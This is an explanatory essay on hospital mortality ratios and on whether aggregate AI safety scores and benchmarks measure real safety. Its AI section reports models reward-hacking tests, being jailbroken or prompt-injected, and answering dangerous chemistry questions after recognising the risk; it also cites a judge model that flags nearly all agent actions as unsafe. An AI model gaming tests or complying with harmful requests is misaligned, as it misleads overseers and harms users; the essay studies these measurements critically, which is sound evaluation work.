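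In Digital Health's *Warning that NHS league tables must not be ‘instruments of blame’*, NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, says that more data will help people choose where to go and demand better care. Catia Nicodemo, a health economist at Brunel University, doubts that many patients will use the data this way, because they often take their doctor's recommendation and go to the nearest suitable hospital. She worries more about staff. If doctors and nurses avoid low-ranked hospitals, those hospitals will find it harder to improve, and their rank will stay low.

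However, publishing these measures can work even if patients don't use them to choose hospitals. Managers care about their reputations, and the threat of embarrassment may be enough. Elkeles and Taylor (2025), who lead bodies that represent NHS organisations, accept that well-designed league tables could help, but warn that the worst lead to naming and shaming and make organisations more closed.

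Better records are another possible benefit. NHS Providers, the trusts' association, expects some discomfort to be healthy if it pushes trusts to collect and analyse their data properly. It also says that many mental health and community trusts lack the systems to produce good data, however hard they try. Better recording will also change the scores, so a rising score is hardest to interpret in the first years of a new table.

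A false alarm is much more serious when managers lose their jobs over it than when it leads to a visit from inspectors. In March 2026 the government named five trusts for an intensive recovery programme, with changes of leadership "where necessary". The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health and Social Care Secretary welcomes large fall in NHS dissatisfaction* (2026) describes them as trusts at the bottom of the tables that also had the longest waits, persistent financial problems and a high turnover of leaders. Together, these separate concerns are a much sounder basis for removing a chief executive than a rank that one metric can change.

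## What are mortality ratios still useful for?

A mortality ratio may help a regulator decide which hospital to visit next, even if it is too weak as evidence to justify removing a chief executive. Brian Jarman and Roger Taylor, a co-founder of Dr Foster, defended the HSMR on these grounds. Taylor told the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry that the company did not intend the ratio to be punitive. In *Quality of care and patient safety in the UK*, Jarman called it a trigger for hard questions. Their defence holds if inspectors find poor care more often at hospitals with high ratios than at others, and if a wasted visit does little harm.

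### The evidence for a signpost

Jarman's simplest argument is that deaths are easy to count. Staff can miss a blood clot or disagree about how bad a pressure ulcer is, but they know which patients died on their wards. A hospital therefore can't lower its count of observed deaths by looking less hard, as it can with clots. But the other half of the ratio, expected deaths, still depends on what coders write down.

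He also compared the HSMR with patient surveys, which don't depend on coders. Patients at hospitals with the highest ratios gave more dissatisfied answers to five questions:

- whether doctors had discussed their fears with them
- whether relatives had enough chance to talk to a doctor
- whether staff had explained what their medicines were for
- whether staff had told them about side effects
- whether they would recommend the hospital

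The Inquiry's report calls the link significant without giving its size. Hospitals in poor areas might also have patients who are both sicker and less happy for the same reasons, which lie outside the hospital. But the Birmingham researchers, who thought Dr Foster's method was unfit for use, found a similar pattern, so the link probably isn't an accident of Jarman's analysis.

Mortality ratios can still help a regulator with few inspectors choose which hospitals to inspect. Even in the model by Girling, Lilford and colleagues, who are sceptical of the ratios, inspecting the hospitals with the highest ratios would find up to three or four times as many bad hospitals as choosing at random.

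A mortality ratio's usefulness depends largely on how people respond to a high result. Dr Foster advised hospitals to check, in order, whether they had submitted wrong data or coded it differently from other hospitals, whether something extraordinary had happened, whether local health services worked in an unusual way, and whether there was a problem with care. If the answers pointed to one team, it advised managers to find out what support that team needed.

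A hospital that works through this list in order examines patient care fourth, and Stafford's managers never got past checking the coding. A hospital could easily do the checks together, since a doctor who opens a dead patient's notes to check the diagnosis code can also judge whether the treatment was good.

### How the monthly alerts work

An annual ratio arrives late and averages across the whole hospital. In April 2007, Jarman's unit at Imperial College began sending hospitals monthly alerts about 43 diagnoses and 76 procedures, with copies to the regulator. The system later covered 122 groups, according to *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018).

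The method is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which keeps a running score for each condition at each hospital. The score changes with every patient, by an amount that depends on *p*, the patient's predicted risk of death:

*If the patient dies, add ln (2 / (1 + p)). If the patient survives, subtract ln (1 + p).*

The 2 is there because the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, and doubling them to 2 to 9 raises the risk to about 18%. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset later bad ones.

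Suppose every patient with some condition has a 10% risk of death. Each death adds 0.60 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.095. If 10 of every 100 patients die, as predicted, the score tends to lose 2.6 points per 100 patients and stays close to zero. If the odds of death have doubled and 18 die, the score gains about 3.1 points. With an alert threshold of 4.5, the chart would typically signal after about 150 patients, by which point 27 would have died instead of the expected 15.

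Twelve extra deaths would raise the annual ratio of a hospital with 1,000 expected deaths only from 100 to 101.2. The alerts can therefore detect a failure in one service that would barely change the hospital-wide figure.

Imperial sent an alert for a chart only if its chance of a false alarm was below one in 1,000. With 119 charts at each of about 140 trusts, there could still be up to 17 false alarms in whatever period that limit covers.

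Jarman told the Inquiry that by August 2010 the regulator had reviewed and closed 87 of the alerts, 74 from Imperial and 13 from the Healthcare Commission's own programme. It closed 42 after analysing them internally, followed up 37 with the trusts, and escalated the other eight, all of which concerned Mid Staffordshire.

By that count, the alerts identified one failing hospital in more than three years. They may have achieved more, because trusts may have found and fixed problems after some of the 37 alerts the regulator followed up. The regulator may also have closed alerts that deserved more attention, since inspectors in 2013 found poor care at hospitals whose ratios had been high for years.

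*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a paper by Imperial's researchers, describes the alerts as critical in triggering the first investigation at Stafford. The alerts did lead the Healthcare Commission to question the trust, but Francis gave most of the credit to the patients and relatives who kept complaining.

### Fourteen hospitals with high ratios

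The largest test of using mortality ratios to decide which hospitals to investigate came after Francis's report. In February 2013 the Prime Minister asked Bruce Keogh, the NHS's medical director, to examine hospitals with persistently high mortality. Keogh chose 14 trusts that had been outliers on the SHMI or the HSMR for two years running (Keogh, 2013, *Review into the quality of care and treatment*).

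Each trust received a team of about 15 to 20 people, including patients, student nurses, junior doctors, senior clinicians and managers. The teams spent two or three days on the wards and later returned unannounced. They ran about 70 focus groups with staff and heard from about 750 people at public meetings.

The review teams found problems at all 14 trusts, some serious enough to need immediate action, such as closing operating theatres and changing stroke services at night and weekends. At almost every trust, staff were poor at monitoring patients who were getting worse. Twelve trusts had recorded "never events", serious mistakes such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. The government's announcement, *Jeremy Hunt sets out plans to tackle mediocrity and inadequate leadership*, reports that some staff had worked 12 days in a row. Eleven trusts went into special measures,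 which meant outside help and a review of their leadership.

The best evidence for the mortality ratio in Keogh's review is that other information had given less warning of problems. Eight of the 14 hospitals appeared from staffing data to have no particular problem with nurse numbers, but the review teams often found wards with too few nurses. Only one trust had poor results on most measures of patient experience, but most of the trusts needed to improve that experience. Earlier inspectors had passed many of these hospitals despite their high mortality.

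Jarman adds that 11 of the 14 trusts already had significantly high ratios in the 2007 *Good Hospital Guide*, including ten of the 11 that went into special measures. On his account, officials could have sent inspectors six years earlier. But he starts from the trusts that Keogh inspected, which leaves out any trust that had a high ratio in 2007 but good care. Jarman also had a stake in the argument, since he ran the unit that calculated the ratios and declared a consultancy fee from Dr Foster Intelligence.

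### What Keogh's review could not show

Keogh inspected only hospitals with high mortality, so he had no ordinary hospitals to compare them with. The teams' findings show that care at these 14 trusts needed to improve, but not that it was worse than elsewhere, which anyone using the ratio to choose hospitals needs to know.

Similar teams might well have found urgent problems at most hospitals. Keogh traced high mortality to pressures that all NHS hospitals face to some degree, such as busy emergency departments, the care of elderly patients and the difficulty of recruiting good staff. If nine hospitals in ten had urgent problems, 14 hospitals picked at random would all have them about 23% of the time. The teams also knew why they had been sent, and people who expect to find poor care may look harder for it.

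The placing of 11 trusts in special measures is somewhat better evidence, because that verdict is more severe and presumably rarer. But nobody knew how many of the other trusts would have received it after the same kind of inspection.

Keogh also reports that the SHMI and the HSMR generated completely different lists of outliers. Spiegelhalter (2013), in *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?*, compares the two measures at three of the trusts. Basildon was an outlier only on the SHMI and Burton only on the HSMR, and both went into special measures. Blackpool, which was high on both, did not. Three trusts are too few to prove much, but Spiegelhalter reasonably infers that many trusts with ordinary ratios might also have been found to have problems if anyone had looked.

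The Care Quality Commission (2014) inspected all 14 trusts again with a new, more thorough method. If it used the same method at ordinary trusts, its reports could supply the missing comparison, ideally from inspectors who didn't know the ratios. Although Keogh's own review started from mortality ratios, he told the regulator to use a broader set of triggers for inspections, because poor care does not always show up in mortality rates.

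### Where "13,000 needless deaths" came from

Shortly before Keogh's report came out, the *Sunday Telegraph* reported that 13,000 people had "died needlessly" at the 14 trusts. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician who had led the statistical work for the Bristol inquiry, traced the number to the difference between observed and expected deaths there from 2005 to 2012. The newspaper credited research by Jarman, and anyone could calculate the figure from data on his website. Spiegelhalter could not establish who had briefed the journalists.

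Keogh's report contains no such number. It calls using these ratios to count avoidable deaths "clinically meaningless and academically reckless".

The total was bound to be large because officials had picked the trusts for their high ratios. The excess at these trusts would add up to thousands of deaths whether the cause was poor care, missing diagnoses or a shortage of hospices. The newspaper made the same mistake as people who read Stafford's excess as a count of victims.

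Spiegelhalter's main complaint is that journalists and politicians didn't understand that about half of all trusts always have "higher than expected" mortality. In the SHMI for 2012, 80 of 142 trusts did. Under the HSMR's outlier rule, 29 of those trusts were high outliers, and under the SHMI's stricter rule, 11 were. A BBC article had defined an outlier as any trust with more deaths than expected, which would include all 80.

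He recommends the phrase "above expected range", with a clear definition, and no translation into numbers of deaths.

### The outliers of 2026

NHS England now follows most of this advice. In its August 2026 release, it says that the gap between observed and expected deaths isn't a count of avoidable deaths, and that the SHMI "is not a measure of quality of care". It still calls a high result a smoke alarm, but HSJ's *Hospital mortality rates 'should not be smoke alarm' for poor quality* reports that a major study advised the NHS against even that use.

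Eleven trusts were in the higher band in August, up from nine in the May release. Low results were more stable than high ones. Seven of the eight trusts in the lower band had been there a year earlier, compared with five of the 11 in the higher band. One possible reason is that some high results come from temporary data problems.

The release's summary gives no ratios for individual trusts, but newspapers work them out. Head Topics (2026), a news aggregator, carries figures for the year to November 2025. Blackpool had the largest excess, with 2,355 deaths against about 1,785 expected, or 31.9% more. Medway had 30% more deaths than expected and Morecambe Bay 28.8% more.

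Blackpool and Medway, two of the three trusts with the highest ratios today, were also among Keogh's 14 trusts in 2013. This is unlikely to be chance. Lasting weaknesses in care could explain it, but so could lasting differences in patients or records. The press account lists scandals at all three trusts, but reporters would also find some at trusts with ordinary ratios if they looked.

The Blackpool figure should be read with care because NHS England warns in both its May and August releases that a high percentage of the trust's diagnosis codes are invalid. The SHMI gives every patient with an invalid code the typical risk for that group. This does little harm if a trust's uncoded patients are typical, but if coders fall behind on long and complicated stays, the uncoded patients will be sicker than typical and the SHMI will underestimate their risk.

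If such a patient has a true risk of death of 25% and the model gives her 5%, expected deaths are too low by 0.2. About 2,850 patients like her, less than 4% of the discharges at an average trust, would account for Blackpool's 570 extra deaths. Invalid codes could therefore explain a large part of the excess, though few patients are this ill. Blackpool can find out how much by completing its coding, but Stafford's history suggests that it should examine care at the same time.

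That explanation doesn't apply to Medway, which is on neither release's list of trusts with missing records or invalid codes. A change in reporting might explain its SHMI instead. Some trusts now report patients who go home on the day of an emergency visit in a separate dataset, and NHS England warns that this may raise their SHMI.

### Ratios for single conditions

Hospital-wide ratios combine patients whose survival depends heavily on good care with patients nobody could have saved. A ratio for a single condition can avoid some of this mixing. It can also adjust for risk factors that specialists record for that condition. Adjusting for stroke severity, for example, removed six of 23 apparent outliers among stroke services. In the model by Girling and colleagues, preventable deaths can explain much more of the variation between hospitals when they make up a larger share of all deaths. Ratios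 for single conditions should therefore be most informative where treatment saves many lives.

MBRRACE-UK, a national programme that investigates the deaths of mothers and babies, publishes adjusted death rates for babies at each trust. A trust gets a red rating if its rate is at least 5% higher than that of similar trusts. In a March 2026 HSJ story carried by Patient Safety Learning, Brad Manktelow, a study author, says these rates aren't definitive measures of quality but are good enough to show where extra investigations should go. Jarman made much the same claim for the HSMR.

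The disadvantage is having fewer deaths to analyse. If a maternity unit has 25 expected deaths, chance alone gives its ratio a standard deviation of 20 points, with 95% limits of about 61 and 139. Deaths could rise by a fifth undetected, although a doubling would stand out. A 5% margin is far smaller than this variation, so the red ratings are meaningful only if analysts first pool several years or smooth the results towards the average.

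Narrow ratios are therefore suited to detecting large failures in small services, such as the one at Bristol. They need specialists to collect good data, and they cover only the conditions that someone has chosen to monitor. Imperial's alerts cover many more conditions with cruder data.

### What individual reviews can and can't do

Neither kind of ratio explains why patients died, so someone has to examine what happened to them. MBRRACE-UK also does this for mothers, and its latest report covers 252 women who died during pregnancy or within 42 days of giving birth between 2022 and 2024. Mondaq's *Maternal Deaths Rising As Preventable Failures Continue To Cost Lives* (2026) says the reviewers considered 108 of the deaths (43%) potentially preventable. It also says better care might have saved six in ten, so the two figures probably refer to different groups.

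The reviews are more useful for their detail than for the total. They identify missed warning signs of bleeding, clots and pre-eclampsia, and delays in scans, antibiotics and caesarean sections, all of which a hospital can act on. The same article describes a separate inquiry into maternity services at Nottingham's hospitals, where reviewers looked at 12 mothers' deaths and found that none of the women had received care in line with best practice. They had significant or major concerns in three-quarters of the cases. Twelve deaths would barely change the SHMI, since an average trust has about 2,400 deaths a year.

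When reviewers know that a patient died, a decision can look worse to them than it did at the time. They also usually don't see the patients who received the same care and survived, so they can't compare the outcomes.

In 2015 the government wanted to rank hospitals by their avoidable deaths, using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos explain why this would fail. First, a death counts as avoidable if reviewers think the chance of avoiding it was above 50%. Suppose 100 patients die at one hospital and each had a 60% chance of survival with good care. About 60 deaths were avoidable, but the rule counts all 100. If 100 patients die at another hospital and each had a 20% chance, about 20 deaths were avoidable, but the rule counts none. The errors cancel out only if the average chance is 50%, which is very unlikely.

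This could be fixed if reviewers estimated the chance that each death was preventable, and analysts then multiplied the average by the hospital's total number of deaths. The other objection is harder to meet. If 5% of deaths are preventable, 2,000 reviews will find about 100 preventable deaths. England had about 160 acute hospitals, so the reviews would find fewer than one per hospital on average.

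Abel and Lyratzopoulos then consider a much more favourable case, in which a computer selects deaths so well that half of those reviewed are preventable. If each hospital reviewed 13 deaths and there were no real differences between hospitals, chance alone would still give the apparently worst hospitals more than five times as many preventable deaths as the apparently best. About eight hospitals would have ten or more preventable deaths among their 13.

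The numbers from earlier studies make the plan look even weaker. If 3.6% of deaths are preventable, as Hogan and colleagues found, and the share varies between hospitals by 40% of that average, only about 7% of the differences in a ranking based on 12 or 13 reviews per hospital would be real, and the rest would be luck. With 300 reviews per hospital, the real part would rise to about 64%, but the country would need 48,000 reviews a year. The 7% and 64% estimates both assume that reviewers never disagree.

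Abel and Lyratzopoulos acknowledge that the HSMR does better than the plan to replace it because it counts every death in its groups and doesn't require anyone to classify a particular death as avoidable. They still see value in reviews, which can prompt a hospital's leaders to think about the care it gives and provide a national benchmark. Two thousand reviews are enough for the benchmark. If reviewers judged 5% of the deaths preventable, the margin of error from sampling would be about one percentage point.

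## Do aggregate safety scores for AI systems measure safety?

A hospital's mortality ratio is calculated from real deaths, so doctors can check it against the notes of the patients who died. For most AI safety scores, testers write dangerous requests, send them to a model and count the unsafe replies. Every model gets the same requests, so the scores don't need the adjustment that mortality ratios make for how sick patients are. But no one is harmed in a test, so the results alone can't show whether models with better scores do less harm when people use them.

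An aggregate safety score combines many observations into a single number, grade or rank meant to show how safe an AI system or its developer is. The scores in use in 2026 are mostly benchmark results, company scorecards, and risk ratings that developers give their own models.

### What the scores combine

AILuminate, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is a large benchmark, or standard test, for chatbots. Version 1.0 of its safety test, still current in mid-2026, covers 12 categories of hazard. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language, and a group of other AI models judges whether each reply breaks the rules. The chatbot is graded Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, based on the share of replies judged to break them.

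Most of these grades are relative, like a mortality ratio. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference point combines the results of two small, downloadable models, chosen because they did best on the test. A system graded Good is about as safe as that reference. Only the Excellent grade has a fixed standard, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* sets at fewer than 0.1% of replies breaking the rules.

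MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 systems with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With jailbreaks, 35 of the 39 got a lower grade, including five that fell from Good to Poor. No system did better than Good with jailbreaks, and none was Excellent even without them. The Good band in the charts runs from 7.7% to 23.1% of replies breaking the rules, so one Good system can break them three times as often as another. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them.

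The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts used public documents and companies' survey answers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute still listed this edition as its latest in early December.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got the highest grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition and fell 0.02 short of one this time, so its lower grade may reflect a very small change.

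The overall grade also averages very different things. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of far more capable future systems. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing and four cover existential safety. The index is therefore mainly a judgement of how responsibly companies behave, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that it doesn't certify how safely any model performs in use.

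Developers usually rate their models' risk as a level rather than an average. A company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests each new model for them, and decides whether the model has reached a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. The rating describes what a model could do, which may have little relation to how often it causes harm.

Outsiders can't easily compare these ratings. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that companies differ in which attacks they try, how many attempts they allow and who judges the results. The survey treats a company's report on its model as evidence of what the company tested, but not as independent evidence that the model is safer than a rival's.

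Like a high mortality ratio, a high rating is also useful only if it leads to action. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that governments have not yet created a durable alternative.

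### How one answer can earn 0.690

A more basic problem with some benchmarks is that a model can get a respectable score without telling safe from unsafe at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents, models that can act through software, for instance by sending emails. In one, R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of what agents did as safe or unsafe.

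R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines two questions: how many of the unsafe records the model caught, and how many of its "unsafe" labels were right. It can be written as:

*F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)*

Suppose 53 of 100 records are unsafe and 47 are safe. One model labels every record unsafe without reading it. Another catches only about half of the unsafe records but almost never raises a false alarm.

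| | Always "unsafe" | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe records caught | 53 of 53 | 27 of 53 |
| Safe records wrongly flagged | 47 of 47 | 1 of 47 |
| F1 | 106 ÷ 153 = 0.69 | 54 ÷ 81 = 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The model that ignores the records' content has the higher F1 score. F1 doesn't count safe records that a model correctly leaves alone, so the 46 that the cautious model cleared don't directly raise its score. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and safe records, does count them, and it correctly ranks the cautious model higher.

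A model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score that depends only on the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge that share is 52.7%, so the score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. If the share were 80%, the score would be 0.89.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Judge on 21 models, and five scored below 0.690. They say that all five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones, but this overstates the ability of at least one, Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 was barely better than guessing.

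Comparing two models near the 0.690 line is more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of them, yet its published rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70. A developer choosing a model to supervise its agents would see almost the same score for both, but Llama would stop nearly everything the agents did.

This weakness of F1 has been known for years and is easy to fix by publishing the counts of correct and incorrect labels. But it is a fault in one benchmark's scoring and is weak evidence about other benchmarks.

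### Three benchmarks, three rankings

The rest of the audit concerns what happens when a developer treats one benchmark as a measure of safety in general. Wang and colleagues had results for the same 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests how well a model judges other agents' records, InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The table shows four of the models, with ranks calculated from the published scores. The R-Judge column uses the share of safe records cleared.

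| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 (joint 11th) | 0.89 (4th) | 0.31 (16th) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks as either the safest of the 18 models or one of the least safe, depending on the column. This may be partly because AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe, and a small model may fail often. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on a test of scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

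The disagreement resembles the one Shahian and colleagues found when four companies' methods gave conflicting mortality ratings to the same hospitals. It is less of a problem for the benchmarks, because the four mortality methods were all supposed to measure the same thing and these three are not. An agent can be good at resisting hidden instructions and bad at refusing a harmful job, so it is a mistake to read any one of the scores as a measure of how safe the agent is.

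Small samples made the relationship look clearer than it was. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

The 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also rank differently from test to test. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to manipulate by prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks.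 Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reward-hacked 62.8% of the time.

Anthropic's models were near the top on both measures, and models that anyone can download tended to do worse on both. Broad differences between groups of models may therefore be consistent across tests even though the ranking of individual models is not. Gray Swan sells testing to AI companies, but says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps control of the findings.

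### What HarmBench adds together

The same problem can occur within a single benchmark. HarmBench consists of prompts designed to get harmful replies, and its total score seems to measure how reliably a model refuses. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether one such trait could explain the results, using data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five sets of tests into one number.

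Four of the five sets might measure refusal. Three of these could no longer distinguish between the models because nearly every model passed nearly every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Hospitals' scores for giving patients treatment to prevent blood clots had the same problem. Of the four, only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still showed differences worth analysing.

The researchers had results for 81 models on 398 prompts. If refusal is one trait, then a model's overall tendency to refuse, together with the difficulty of each prompt, should predict which prompts it passes. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted the hidden results. They then compared one trait with three, one for each kind of prompt in HarmBench:

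- 199 standard prompts, which ask directly for something harmful
- 99 contextual prompts, which put the request inside a longer scenario
- 100 copyright prompts, which ask for protected text

Using three traits gave better predictions than using one in every trial. The best one-trait model typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for the three-trait model (both converted from the researchers' error scores).

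Most of the difference probably comes from copyright. Whether a model can reproduce a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, so a model that never memorised it passes without refusing anything. The standard and contextual results had a correlation of 0.79, while the copyright results had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with them.

An invented pair of models shows why this matters. Both pass 267 of the 398 prompts, or 67%.

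| | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 180 of 199 | 80 of 99 | 7 of 100 | 267 |
| Model B | 110 of 199 | 60 of 99 | 97 of 100 | 267 |

Model A fails 19 of the direct harmful requests and Model B fails 89. A school choosing a chatbot would care far more about this difference than about song lyrics, but the total doesn't show it.

With the copyright prompts removed, the evidence against a single trait is much weaker. Two traits still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. The remaining 298 prompts may be close enough to one scale for many purposes. Stewart and colleagues also used two AI models to judge the replies and studied one release of one leaderboard, so the finding may not hold for HarmBench as its makers score it.

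### What most benchmarks leave out

In January 2026, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 81% cover only risks that the designers knew about and specified in advance, and 79% reduce safety mainly to a pass or fail rate. In 68%, the model gets one message and gives one reply.

Real conversations are longer, and a person who wants a harmful answer can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, a test with one attempt per request would show a 5% failure rate, but someone who tried 15 times would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica. MLCommons says its own jailbreak test is limited by its use of single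 exchanges and by AI judges whose error rates are too high for high-stakes decisions.

Errors by AI judges matter most for the best systems. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 500 and the testers don't correct for this, a perfect chatbot will appear to break the rules 0.2% of the time, which is twice the limit for an Excellent grade.

A pass rate also treats every kind of failure as equally common. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of each kind of request that a model fails to refuse by how often people make that kind of request. They illustrate this using Claude 3 Haiku's benchmark results and a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

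| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Share of real queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to its inputs. The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from the other two columns.

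The four refusal rates average 90%, or 85% when weighted by how often people make each kind of request. Weighting by frequency alone would make self-harm requests count for little, even though one bad answer could lead to a death. PSI-90 avoids this problem with its harm weights. Only 36 of the 210 AI benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the scale in just 14 of those 36.

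The counts come from manual coding and are meant to show trends, not precise measurements. Even if they are off by a fair margin, most safety benchmarks would still consist of single exchanges about familiar risks.

### Does any score predict harm in use?

Hogan and colleagues could test the mortality ratio because they could read dead patients' notes. An equivalent test for AI would involve measuring how much harm each of a few dozen deployed systems did and checking whether those with better safety scores did less. No published study appears to have done this for a benchmark, a company scorecard or a developer's risk rating.

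The closest evidence is discouraging but indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how systems behave in the real world. It cites a case in which error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These findings show that a good score doesn't rule out harm, but not whether a better score makes harm less likely, which is what a buyer comparing two products wants to know.

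Wang and colleagues compared their benchmarks with three outside measures: success on ordinary tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. The only strong correlation was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, at 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. This counts in AgentHarm's favour because the two tests use different prompts and methods. But both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they may share blind spots.

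The other links were too weak to detect with about 20 models. The comparison with task success was likely to detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed real but moderate links. Wang and colleagues state that none of the three outside measures estimates harm in deployment.

Suppose one chatbot gives a seriously harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and another does so in 2 of every 1,000. In a proper test, reviewers would have to read about 23,500 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Companies keep those conversations private. Many harms also happen after the conversation ends, when someone acts on bad advice, so reviewers would not find them in the conversation itself.

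The amount of harm also depends on how many people use a system and for what, so even an accurate failure rate would not measure it. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm to teenagers who ask chatbots about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as high, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The researchers describe the figures as illustrations based on assumptions, not observed harm.

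Krishan (2026) points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic topped the AI Safety Index while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used and that a human had kept the final decision. The index's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements" but still gave it the highest grade for current harms, a B−. One disputed event doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, but a reader who saw only the grades would not learn of the reviewers' criticism.

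### What the scores are good for

Benchmarks have some advantages over hospital statistics. They cost little to run because software sends the prompts and judges the replies, and testers can repeat them on every new version of a model before anyone uses it. A developer can also run the same test before and after changing a model, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patients twice to see whether a change in care helped. AILuminate's jailbreak results are convincing largely because they compare each system with itself.

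The results are most useful when they identify a particular failure. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, which helps developers see what needs work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a more specific example, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale ran about 30 models on its 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The models often recognised that a question was potentially dangerous and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find them. Developers can learn from this that teaching a model to recognise risky questions is not enough, and that the weak point is how it responds after recognising the risk.

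*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defends safety tests on statistical grounds. It accepts the recent criticisms of them but argues that the useful question is which claims a test of a given size can support. A model that gave harmful replies to 1% of prompts would get through 520 prompts without a failure only about once in 200 tries, so a clean run of that length is strong evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, AILuminate's standard for Excellent, takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. With the 12,000 prompts in the official test, a model could fail up to six and still show this with the same confidence.

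This reasoning is sound for prompts like those in the test. It doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts, such as requests spread over a long conversation, and sending more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends adding a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Benchmark results can be part of that evidence.

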